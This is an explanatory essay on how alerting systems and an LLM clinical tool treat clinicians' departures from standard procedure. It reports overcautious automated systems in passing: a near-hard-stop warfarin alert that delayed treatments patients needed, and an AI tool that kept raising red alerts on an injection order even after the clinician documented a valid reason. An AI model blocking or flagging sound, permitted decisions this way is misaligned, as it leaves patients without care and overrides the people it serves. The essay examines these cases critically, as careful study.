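# Error or expertise? How AI systems should treat human deviations from standard procedure

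## What counts as a deviation, and what a system can do about one

Hospitals, warehouses, airlines and software companies run systems that compare a person's actions with a standard, which may be a procedure, a recommendation or a prediction. A deviation is an action that differs from that standard. Some deviations are errors. Others are skilled, meaning that the person knew or noticed something the standard leaves out and served the goal better than the standard action would have. A system can't reverse every deviation without undoing good decisions, or allow every deviation without letting errors through, so its designers need a way to tell error from expertise and a policy for the cases in which they can't.

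A case from a mental health hospital shows why this is hard. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, a qualitative study with nursing staff, an experienced nurse describes giving a patient co-codamol (codeine with paracetamol) instead of the codeine ordered. The patient had taken co-codamol since admission, and the order had changed very recently. The nurse was busy, saw the word "codeine", remembered the old drug and gave that.

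Now suppose that ten minutes earlier, at the bedside, the doctor had decided to put the patient back on co-codamol and told the nurse, but had not yet updated the chart. Because of that conversation, giving co-codamol is good nursing rather than an error. The medication record doesn't include the conversation, so it shows the same order, drug, patient and time in both cases, and software that checks the drug against the order finds the same mismatch.

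### Slips, mistakes and violations

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, sorted unsafe acts by where the failure lies. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, as when a nurse meant to give the current drug but gave the old one. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a dose. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. For example, a newly qualified nurse at the same hospital misunderstood how to dose "when required" medicines over 24 hours. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) cites the operators at Chernobyl, who broke plant procedures by switching off successive safety systems, which created the immediate trigger for the explosion.

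The nurse who acts on a spoken order may also commit a violation if the hospital's rule is to give only what the chart orders. So "violation" means that an act broke a rule, whether or not the act was wise.

Reason (1995) argues in *Understanding adverse events* that different types of error need different methods of risk management, and the same holds for a machine's response. Someone who has slipped will usually agree as soon as a colleague points it out, because the act departs from what they intended. Someone making a mistake is doing what they intended, so they have no such mismatch to notice. The Flight Safety Foundation reproduces Reason's remark that mistakes can pass unnoticed for long periods and remain a matter of debate even once found, since it is not always obvious what the ideal plan would have been. The same uncertainty limits an observer, who cannot justifiably call a departure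 from the usual plan an error without knowing what the best plan was.

In the mental health hospital study, sixteen of the reported errors involved slips or lapses, five involved mistakes and one a violation. In *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*, 34 junior doctors reported 105 errors, and slips were again the most common type, followed by violations. These figures are some evidence of how errors divide among the types, but a designer can't use them to estimate how likely the next deviation is to be an error, because both studies collected only errors and left out departures that turned out well.

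Data on successful deviations are hard to collect. Reason describes organisations that have very few accidents given the hazards they face, such as nuclear aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Their managers regard human variability, in the form of timely adjustments to changing events, as one of their main safeguards. When an adjustment works, no accident occurs, so nobody files a report. A system trained only on incident reports will therefore tend to overestimate how often deviations are errors.

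Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, the work as its planners picture it and write it down, from work-as-done, the work as people carry it out. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, argue that things go right because people adjust what they do to the conditions they meet, and that investigators should understand these ordinary adjustments before trying to explain the occasional failure. They give the example of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, where an analyst who studies only failures ignores the 9,999 other occasions. The rate is only illustrative, and nobody has counted how many of those occasions involved a departure from procedure or how many of the departures helped. But the argument does remove the presumption that the written version is the correct one. An article on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, warns that people who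 compare the two versions often presume this without noticing, and then see differences in one direction only.

The presumption can enter software too. In *OntoPret*, Ellis, Severyn and colleagues (2025) offer an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and axioms that software can reason with, for machines that work beside people. They build on Reason's error types and acknowledge that distinguishing errors from intentional variations and changes of goal remains an active area of research. However, their axioms put behaviour into three mutually exclusive classes (task-oriented, deviation and deception), and a deviation can only support an interpretation of the type "contradiction". "Contradiction" here means a mismatch with expectation, which is weaker than "error". Still, none of the three classes fits an unexpected act that advanced the task, so a robot on an assembly line would have to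 classify a skilled worker's shortcut with the slips.

### Knowledge that the inputs leave out

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a fact missing from a formula in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible forecaster would abandon the 90% estimate. The formula may still be excellent, since broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included a variable for them. The bedside conversation is a broken leg in this sense because it is private information, a relevant fact that the person has and the system's inputs do not contain.

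Meehl's evidence was against deferring to professionals as readily as the broken-leg example alone would suggest. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), recount that he reviewed about twenty studies comparing human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical models. The models did better in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In a later meta-analysis of 136 studies, the mechanical method did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because anyone can check it and its effect on an evening out is close to certain. Most reasons a professional thinks of can't be checked so easily, and their effects are less certain.

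A deviation can be noise caused by inconsistency, with neither a bad plan nor private information behind it. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test profiles. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments, then tested both on new cases. The models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the clinicians' habits more consistently.

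Other knowledge is tacit, which means a person uses it without being able to state it readily. Kahneman and Klein report research by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter on nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. The researchers then took them through specific incidents and drew out a range of cues. Some were absent from the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. If such a nurse had called for treatment while the tests were negative and could not give a reason, a monitoring system built from the literature of the time would have judged her wrong.

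Kahneman is known for documenting faulty intuitions, and Klein for studying fire commanders who choose well under pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree, but they concluded that an intuitive judgment like hers should be trusted only when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relations between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The neonatal ward meets both conditions. Long-term political forecasting meets neither, and in Philip Tetlock's long study of it, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

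Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions had a superb record of success. A system that scored his deviations by their outcomes would have learned to defer to him.

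The two conditions concern a task and a person's history with it, so a designer can examine both before any particular deviation occurs. Professional rank is a poor substitute for examining them. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" because nurses, physicians and auditors show real skill in some of their tasks and none in others, so a system would have to track skill by task. Confidence is an even worse guide, since people can feel sure of bad intuitions as well as good ones, and a prompt that reads "Are you sure?" records only that feeling.

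The conditions also suggest where deviations deserve the most respect. Kahneman and Klein find that algorithms clearly outperform people in two settings. In the first, cues are very weak, so consistency matters most and a human departure from the formula is likely to be noise. In the second, the environment is highly predictable and the right action is plain, but people fail through lapses of attention, so a departure is probably a slip. Skilled deviations should be most common between these extremes, in work such as medicine and firefighting, which Kahneman and Klein class as fairly regular. This is an inference from their argument, and they did not test it. Meeting the conditions also doesn't show that a particular deviation was right. The nurse who gave the wrong painkiller had more than five years' experience, and Reason observes that the best people often make the worst mistakes.

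### Four responses and a rule for choosing among them

A system that has found a deviation can leave it alone, ask about it, warn, or step in. Leaving it alone is deference, because the person's decision stands even if the system's own estimate favours another. An inquiry requests a reason or a confirmation but still leaves the decision to the person. In the hospital example, the screen might read, "The order changed from co-codamol to codeine. Has the prescriber changed it back?" A warning supplies information and needs no reply. Stepping in, the only response that overrides the person's decision, can mean blocking the act, as a locked drug cabinet does, or correcting it, as a pump does when it resets the dose.

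Expected losses give a simple way to choose. Let p be the chance that the deviation is an error. Let L_E be the loss if an error stands, L_X the loss if the system reverses a skilled deviation, and c the cost of asking, which includes the person's time and the interruption. Assume for now that the answer settles the matter. Then the expected costs are:

- leaving the act alone: p·L_E
- correcting it: (1−p)·L_X
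- asking: c

Asking is better than leaving the act alone when c < p·L_E, that is, when p > c/L_E. It is better than correcting the act when c < (1−p)·L_X, that is, when p < 1−c/L_X. So the system should ask when p is between c/L_E and 1−c/L_X, leave the act alone when p is below that range, and correct it when p is above.

If L_E = L_X = 100 and c = 5, all in the same unit, the system should ask whenever p is between 5% and 95%. At p = 30%, leaving the deviation alone has an expected loss of 30, correcting it 70, and asking 5. At c = 50 the range vanishes, because even at p = 50% leaving and correcting each have an expected loss of 50, the same as asking. In general, the range exists only when c is below L_E·L_X/(L_E+L_X).

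| Loss if an error stands (L_E) | Loss if a skilled act is reversed (L_X) | Cost of asking (c) | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 5% and 95% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% and 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | no range |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.5% and 95% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 5% and 99.5% |

The rule's obvious weakness is that nobody knows p. It cannot be estimated from the studies of errors, for the reason already given, and the system by definition lacks the private information that would settle it. This matters less when asking is only a small burden, because a designer can then apply the rule knowing only that p is somewhere between 10% and 90%. But the burden grows as the questions become more frequent. Under the fourth row, the system asks whenever the chance of error exceeds one in two hundred, which on a busy ward could mean a constant stream of prompts, and people learn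 to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. The burden also depends on how much time there is, and a pilot close to the ground may have no time to answer.

The assumption that the answer settles the matter is weaker still, because people may confirm without thinking. Suppose a share k of those who are in error click "yes" anyway. The expected loss from asking is then c + k·p·L_E, since those errors go through. The lower limit rises to c/((1−k)·L_E) and the upper limit falls to (L_X−c)/(L_X+k·L_E). With both losses at 100 and c = 5, a k of one half shrinks the range from 5–95% to roughly 10–63%. When k reaches 90%, the range disappears, as it would if every answer were reliable but c were ten times as large.

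Reason's types help to predict k. A nurse who has slipped may well catch the error if the prompt names the change of drug. The newly qualified nurse who misunderstood the dosing would sincerely confirm that she meant to give the dose, so asking her to confirm it would not help. A warning that states the maximum dose in 24 hours would give her the fact she lacks. The Chernobyl operators would presumably have confirmed every switch they turned, so with violations it is more useful to ask why, and somebody has to judge the reason. But if the system requires a justification before it lets an act stand, people with tacit knowledge, such as the neonatal nurses, may be unable to give one and back down, so the question alone can reverse a skilled deviation.

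## Prescription alerts that block or question an unusual order

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, hospital software can check the order before anyone dispenses it. A soft alert is a warning that the doctor can dismiss. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor takes a further step, usually a call to the pharmacy. An order counts as a deviation if it breaks a written safety rule or, in statistical systems, if it is unlikely given what doctors ordered for similar patients.

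### A near-total block on two drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing so. Brian Strom and his colleagues therefore built an alert that was close to a hard stop and tested it in a randomised trial. The pop-up text, reproduced in Strom and Schinnar's *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011), described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the alert only by phoning the pharmacist or entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection.

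The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals and enrolled 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians. The alert was assigned to 985 of them and the usual phone call to the other 986. The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the alert group, and after 13.5% of the 148 orders in the phone-call group that would have set off the alert. The alert worked best in its first three months and then steadily less well, though the groups still differed at the end.

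If a clinician places no new order within ten minutes after an alert, that shows only that they dropped the order. They may have recognised an error, or they may have had a good reason for the order and given up.

The researchers also checked every month for harm from the alert. Of the 52 patients the alerts concerned, four had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, should have had it as a preventive, but nobody prescribed it. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical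 to leave half of the clinicians without it.

Nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar note that finding out would require reviewing the patients who went on to receive both drugs to see what injuries followed. The cost rule depends on the loss from letting an error stand, which is unknown without that review. It seems clear that the block delayed some orders that patients needed. The one accepted reason did little to prevent these delays, since clinicians used it for only seven alerts. It covered a need that the designers had foreseen. A doctor with any other urgent need had to make a phone call, and the delays suggest that some did not.

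### Flagging orders that are rare for similar patients

The warfarin alert rested on a rule that experts had written for one pair of drugs, and such rules catch only errors that somebody has foreseen. A statistical alert compares each order with past orders instead. Saria, Butte and Sheikh (2018), in *Better medicine through machine learning*, describe how. Analysts take historical records and fit a probabilistic model of what usually happens in a given context, for example which doses doctors prescribe to patients with particular characteristics. When a new order arrives, the software calculates its probability in that patient's context and flags it if the probability is very small. Let a be the order, x what the record holds about the patient, and ε a threshold that the designers choose. The software flags the order when

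P(a | x) < ε.

Suppose the records hold 5,000 patients similar to the new one in age, diagnoses and kidney function. Nearly all of them received 5 mg of a drug a day, and 4 received 50 mg. The estimated probability of a 50 mg order is 4/5,000, or 0.08%, so if the threshold is 0.1%, the software flags the order without anyone having written a rule about the maximum dose. The same order would pass in a group of patients where 50 mg is common.

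The result depends heavily on which patient characteristics x includes. With few characteristics, the model groups together patients whom a doctor would treat differently, but with very many, hardly any past patient resembles the new one and the estimates become unreliable.

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, 2012) applies this approach to patient-management decisions, a wider class than prescriptions, and compares each decision with past patient cases. The method is called conditional outlier detection because a decision counts as unusual only relative to the patient's condition.

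MedAware is a commercial system of this kind. In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* (2017), Schiff, Volk and colleagues used it to screen five years of records from 747,985 patients at practices affiliated with two academic medical centres. It generated 15,693 alerts, and reviewers read the patient charts for 300 of them. As Saria and colleagues summarise the results, about three-quarters of the alerts were valid according to the charts, and 75% of those were clinically useful, which works out to about 56% of all alerts.

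A later evaluation, *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020), compared MedAware with an existing alert system. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that 92% of 300 sampled alerts were accurate based on the structured data in the record and 79.7% were clinically valid. The existing system would have missed 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Becton Dickinson, a medical technology company, paid for the study, and several authors disclosed financial ties to the industry.

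Those studies were retrospective. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware ran in a working ward for 16 months alongside an older rule-based system, and the ward's staff assessed every alert. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a favourable account from 2026, says MedAware raised close to a hundredth as many alerts as the older system. It also says the alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes, presumably per alert.

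Reviewers in studies like these usually look only at orders that the software flagged, so they can't count the errors it missed. Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies in the preprint *Machine learning for medication error detection*. They found that the anomaly-detection systems often had a precision (the share of flags that were right) above 75%, but that researchers did not systematically measure recall (the share of errors that the software caught). Chart reviewers also can't see information that never reached the chart, so they may call a sound order an error.

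### Why a rare order may be a sound one

An outlier is an observation so different from the rest that analysts suspect a different mechanism produced it. *Outlier analysis for accelerating clinical discovery* (Janoudi, Uzun and colleagues, 2024) sorts the root causes of clinical outliers into four kinds, only one of which is error. Errors come from people or instruments. Faults are breakdowns of an essential function, such as disease, or the effects of malicious activity, such as fraud. Natural deviations are extreme values that the ordinary process occasionally produces. Novelties come from a mechanism that the model of normal behaviour leaves out.

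| Root cause | Example from Janoudi and colleagues | A comparable prescription (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An extra digit in a patient's recorded weight | A doctor types 50 mg instead of 5 mg |
| Fault | Heart failure that causes shortness of breath | A doctor orders a tiny dose because the patient's kidneys are failing |
| Natural deviation | A very tall person with no disease | A doctor orders a large dose for an exceptionally heavy patient |
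| Novelty | A drug for an unrelated condition that unexpectedly alters the disease under study | A specialist tries a drug for a purpose absent from past records |

A model that lacks the relevant detail about the patient would give all four orders a low probability, although only the typing slip needs correcting. Janoudi and colleagues want to search health records for novelties, since unexpected observations led to discoveries such as aspirin's effect on clotting. They leave it to experts to investigate each outlier, because finding its cause depends largely on knowledge of the field.

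Research on doctors' performance can go wrong if it treats flagged orders as errors. *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors* (Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues, 2020) studied doctors' risk of error at Sheba and counted a machine-learning system's flags as "presumed medication errors". Doctors who treat unusual patients could collect more flags without making more errors. Unless the analysis fully adjusts for differences between patients, the count mixes unusual prescribing with bad prescribing.

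How often a flag is right also depends on how common errors are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors write 10,000 orders, of which 100 are errors, 100 are skilled deviations and 9,800 are routine. The errors and the skilled deviations are equally improbable, so the software flags 60% of each, along with 1% of the routine orders. Of the 218 flags, 60 (28%) mark an error.

| Invented case | Flags on errors | Flags on skilled deviations | Flags on routine orders | Share of flags that mark an error |
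|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 errors, loose threshold | 60 | 60 | 98 | 28% |
| 100 errors, strict threshold | 40 | 40 | 10 | 44% |
| 1,000 errors, loose threshold | 600 | 60 | 89 | 80% |

A stricter threshold removes most false alarms on routine orders, but it can't separate errors from skilled deviations. If the two are equally common and equally improbable, the share of alerts that flag errors can't rise above one half. With ten times as many errors and correspondingly fewer routine orders, the same software reaches 80%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a figure like MedAware's 79.7% would hold on its own wards.

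Errors can also be ordinary. The nurse who gave co-codamol by mistake gave what the patient had been taking since admission, so a model fitted to that patient's earlier doses would have rated it as highly probable. Many doctors can also share a bad habit. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that, among patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) who take one of the newer anticoagulants, 24% take it outside the approved terms. In Asia the figure is 32%. Meta-analyses have linked doses below the approved level to more strokes or other clots, with no matching fall in major bleeding. If underdosing is common in the records, a model built from them will treat a low dose as normal and won't flag it.

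### What newer systems achieve

In the review by Hêche and colleagues, almost every study before 2021 used anomaly detection, but researchers have since increasingly trained models on orders labelled "error" or "no error". These models estimate the chance of error directly rather than inferring it from how rare an order is, but their accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the labels. The labels often come from routine work, such as a pharmacist's decision to query an order, and pharmacists miss some errors. One group trained its model on orders that clinicians had voided, but acknowledged that only about 70% of those were true errors.

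Performance varies widely. A 2025 model from Strasbourg, which used more than two million records, caught 46% of the orders in its test that had led a pharmacist to intervene. A Japanese model for doses of prednisolone, a steroid, caught 95% of the doses that needed correction, but only about one in 77 of its flags was correct (a precision of 0.013). Most groups tested their models on data from a single hospital. A group in Taiyuan, China, also tried its model in practice with orthopaedic surgery patients, and Hêche and colleagues report reductions in cost and length of stay.

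Jeong and colleagues published a more demanding test in September 2026. Their system checks anticoagulant orders at three South Korean hospitals with 44 rules about the patient, 1,129 rules about drug interactions, and a model trained on pharmacists' past interventions. It assigns a risk of 1 to any order that breaks a rule and uses the model's estimate for the rest. The alerts go to pharmacists, who decide whether to contact the prescriber.

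At least two pharmacists reviewed every order in the test periods, including those without an alert, so the researchers could count missed errors as well as false alarms. An order counted as an error if the pharmacists judged that they had to intervene.

| Test | Orders | Errors | Alerts | Alerts judged clinically relevant | Alerts that needed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 466 | 12 | 88 | 89% | 14% |
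| Hospital B | 966 | 82 | 310 | 78% | 26% |
| Hospital C, past orders | 417 | 22 | 117 | 91% | 19% |
| Hospital C, live orders | 31 | 4 | 7 | 86% | 57% |

The system missed no errors in these tests, but each test lasted one to five days, and Jeong and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. They did not measure strokes, bleeding or any other patient outcome.

At Hospital A, all 88 alerts were technically correct, meaning that they fired as designed on accurate data. The pharmacists thought 78 of them were worth reviewing, and only 12 concerned an order that needed intervention. So 100%, 89% or 14% of the alerts were "right", depending on the measure. The MedAware figures of 92% accurate and 79.7% valid are closer to the first two measures than to the third, and they don't measure how many orders would need changing.

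The third measure depends partly on local custom. The share of orders that pharmacists treated as errors ranged from 1.1% in the data used to build the system to 12.9% in the smallest test. Jeong and colleagues attribute the spread partly to differences in how closely pharmacists review orders and in what they think warrants intervention. The model also produced a larger share of the alerts at one outside hospital, probably because more laboratory results were missing there. Missing results can thus trigger an alert about a sound order, although they can also mean that nobody is monitoring the patient.

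### Overrides and the reasons for them

Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see. Jeong and colleagues cite an override rate of 73% for South Korea's national drug-checking system in large hospitals, and rates of 62% to 95% in other countries. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, in the first half of 2023. They excluded warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and counted an alert as overridden if the user neither accepted nor acknowledged it. Eleven kinds of alert had an override rate of about 95% and accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The other kinds had an average override rate of 75%.

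A panel of Mayo staff explained many of these overrides, which mostly reflected a poor fit between the alerts and the clinic's work rather than carelessness or superior judgment. One alert prompted doctors to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It fired whenever a doctor opened the process before the pharmacist had finished their part, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Another, about suicide risk, fired if a diagnosis such as depression appeared anywhere in the patient's list of problems, even if the patient had come in for something else, and staff overrode it 98% of the time. A third kind, about isolation for infected patients, surged around the time the clinic ended universal masking, although the alert's logic had not changed.

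*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a 2025 paper, describes alert fatigue as clinicians becoming less responsive to both important and minor warnings because the number of alerts overwhelms them. The warfarin alert's fading effect may have been an example, though Strom and Schinnar say only that the alert may have begun to wear off.

The override rate alone doesn't show how many overrides were appropriate, and Al Wahsh and colleagues did not assess them individually. The Korean results allow a rough calculation. If a clinician had dismissed all 88 alerts at Hospital A unread, 76 of the dismissals (86%) would have been harmless by the pharmacists' standard, but all 12 errors would have got through. At Hospital B, 74% would have been harmless, and all 82 errors would have got through. Most overrides can therefore be appropriate even when the clinician has exercised no judgment,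 so a high percentage of appropriate overrides is poor evidence of expertise.

Requiring a reason might help, since a person who has to write one must at least read the alert. Studies of alerts give only indirect evidence on this. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Most of the studies fell short of the review's quality criteria, and the randomised trials were less favourable, with a benefit in 8 of 13. The review separates alerts that require a response from passive ones, which only appear on the screen. All four studies of passive alerts found a benefit, as did 8 of the 12 randomised trials of alerts that require a response. Four studies, none of them randomised, are too few to show that passive alerts work as well, but the review gives no sign that requiring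 a response improves prescribing more than a passive alert does.

Doctors' reasons could be more valuable afterwards. If a doctor records that a patient's unusual dose follows a specialist's advice, the next person to review the order and anyone who later trains a model on the records can use a fact that was previously private. At Hospital A, pharmacists already document their interventions with structured reasons, and Jeong and colleagues used those interventions as training labels. But a fixed menu, like the single option in the warfarin window, can't capture a reason that its designers didn't think of.

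Pharmacists can also screen alerts before they reach the doctor. Jeong and colleagues cite a study of PharmaCheck, a screening tool for adverse drug events, in which pharmacists' filtering raised the share of worthwhile alerts from 20.1% to 71%. Pharmacists can read the free-text notes, which the Korean software does not use, and phone the prescriber about orders that still look wrong. This takes pharmacists' time, and Hospital B had 310 alerts to check in five days for anticoagulants alone.

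## A language model that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya

A large language model can read clinicians' free-text notes, which the Korean software leaves out and which often contain the reason for an unusual order. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has built one called AI Consult into its electronic record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and its first large study. Its users are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and then treat patients of every age with every kind of complaint. A deviation here is a difference between what the clinician has written and what the model rates as acceptable, based on the notes and a summary of clinical guidelines.

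### What happens during a visit

The software sends the record to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each time the clinician leaves one of five fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The model takes under three seconds on average to return a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every final decision and can leave the plan unchanged even after a red alert.

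In one case, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The stool test had found no parasites, so the model returned a red alert that the drug was not indicated, and the clinician removed it. After such a change, the model checks the record again and usually returns yellow or green.

Because the model rereads the notes, a clinician can try to clear an alert by writing down a good reason for the decision, but this doesn't always work. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". An injection is a sensible choice for someone who can't keep tablets down, and that reason was in the notes the model checks.

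Penda's staff had to decide how much deviation to tolerate and when to run the check. Early versions raised red alerts over missing details of the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but satisfying them all would have changed the clinics' way of working too drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

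### Fewer graded errors

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software logged alerts that nobody saw. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the reported figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the written records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about a tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the software.

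| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result for tests was no longer statistically significant, but the other three results still were. The graders often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

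Penda also tracked how often clinicians left a red alert unresolved, meaning the model's last response on some part of the visit was still red. At the start this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. They then coached clinicians, told each one their rate and how it ranked among colleagues, and recognized those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The share of visits with a red alert at the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues interpret as clinicians learning to avoid the problems in advance.

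This measure is a poor guide to whether clinicians were right. Korom and colleagues give three possible explanations for a high rate (clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or chose not to act on them) and call all three "failure modes". A clinician who rejects a mistaken alert is therefore scored the same as one who dismisses it unread, and the coaching pushes both to comply. By the end, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no red alerts unresolved. Among those with the highest rates, the rate rose towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been disengaged. The study didn't test whether some of them had good reasons for leaving alerts unresolved.

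Two patients died in cases that reached Penda's safety reporting system. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The software, running in the background without showing its output to the clinician, had logged several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The model had recommended oxygen and a fresh check of the child's breathing, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on screen and Penda did not yet track whether clinicians acknowledged them. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, so the infant's death can't count as an example of a clinician wrongly overruling the model. The reviewers considered both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of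 the tool, and found no report in which its advice had caused harm.

### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This time nobody offered extra incentives to use it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

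Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

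The notes and plans did improve. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated those with the tool higher on all three measures:

- appropriate diagnosis: odds ratio 1.74 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36)
- comprehensive notes: 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27)
- appropriate treatment plan: 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34)

The process of care improved, but outcomes were similar. Agweyu and colleagues think this is probably because patients' recovery depends heavily on things outside the clinic and because the trial was limited in size. They had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They say failures were rarer than expected, although the rate without the tool was 2.0%, exactly what they had planned for. They add that Penda's standards were already high, that two weeks may be too short to see a benefit, and that better process may still lead to better outcomes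 eventually.

Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Reviewers judge a treatment plan from what the clinician wrote, and a fuller note makes the same plan look better justified. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was about 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool and 490 for those without it. In the trial, spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), so some prescribing changed. But the trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, though that comparison included few patients and had a wide margin of error. The trial's results don't settle which explanation is right.

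### When graders count a sound decision as an error

Graders who compare a decision with a guideline can mark a skilled deviation as an error. The 2025 grading instructions partly reduce this risk. They describe good treatment as "individualized and guideline-concordant". A medicine that is reasonable and safe but not the standard first choice scores 3, which isn't an error. The graders also knew which resources the clinics had.

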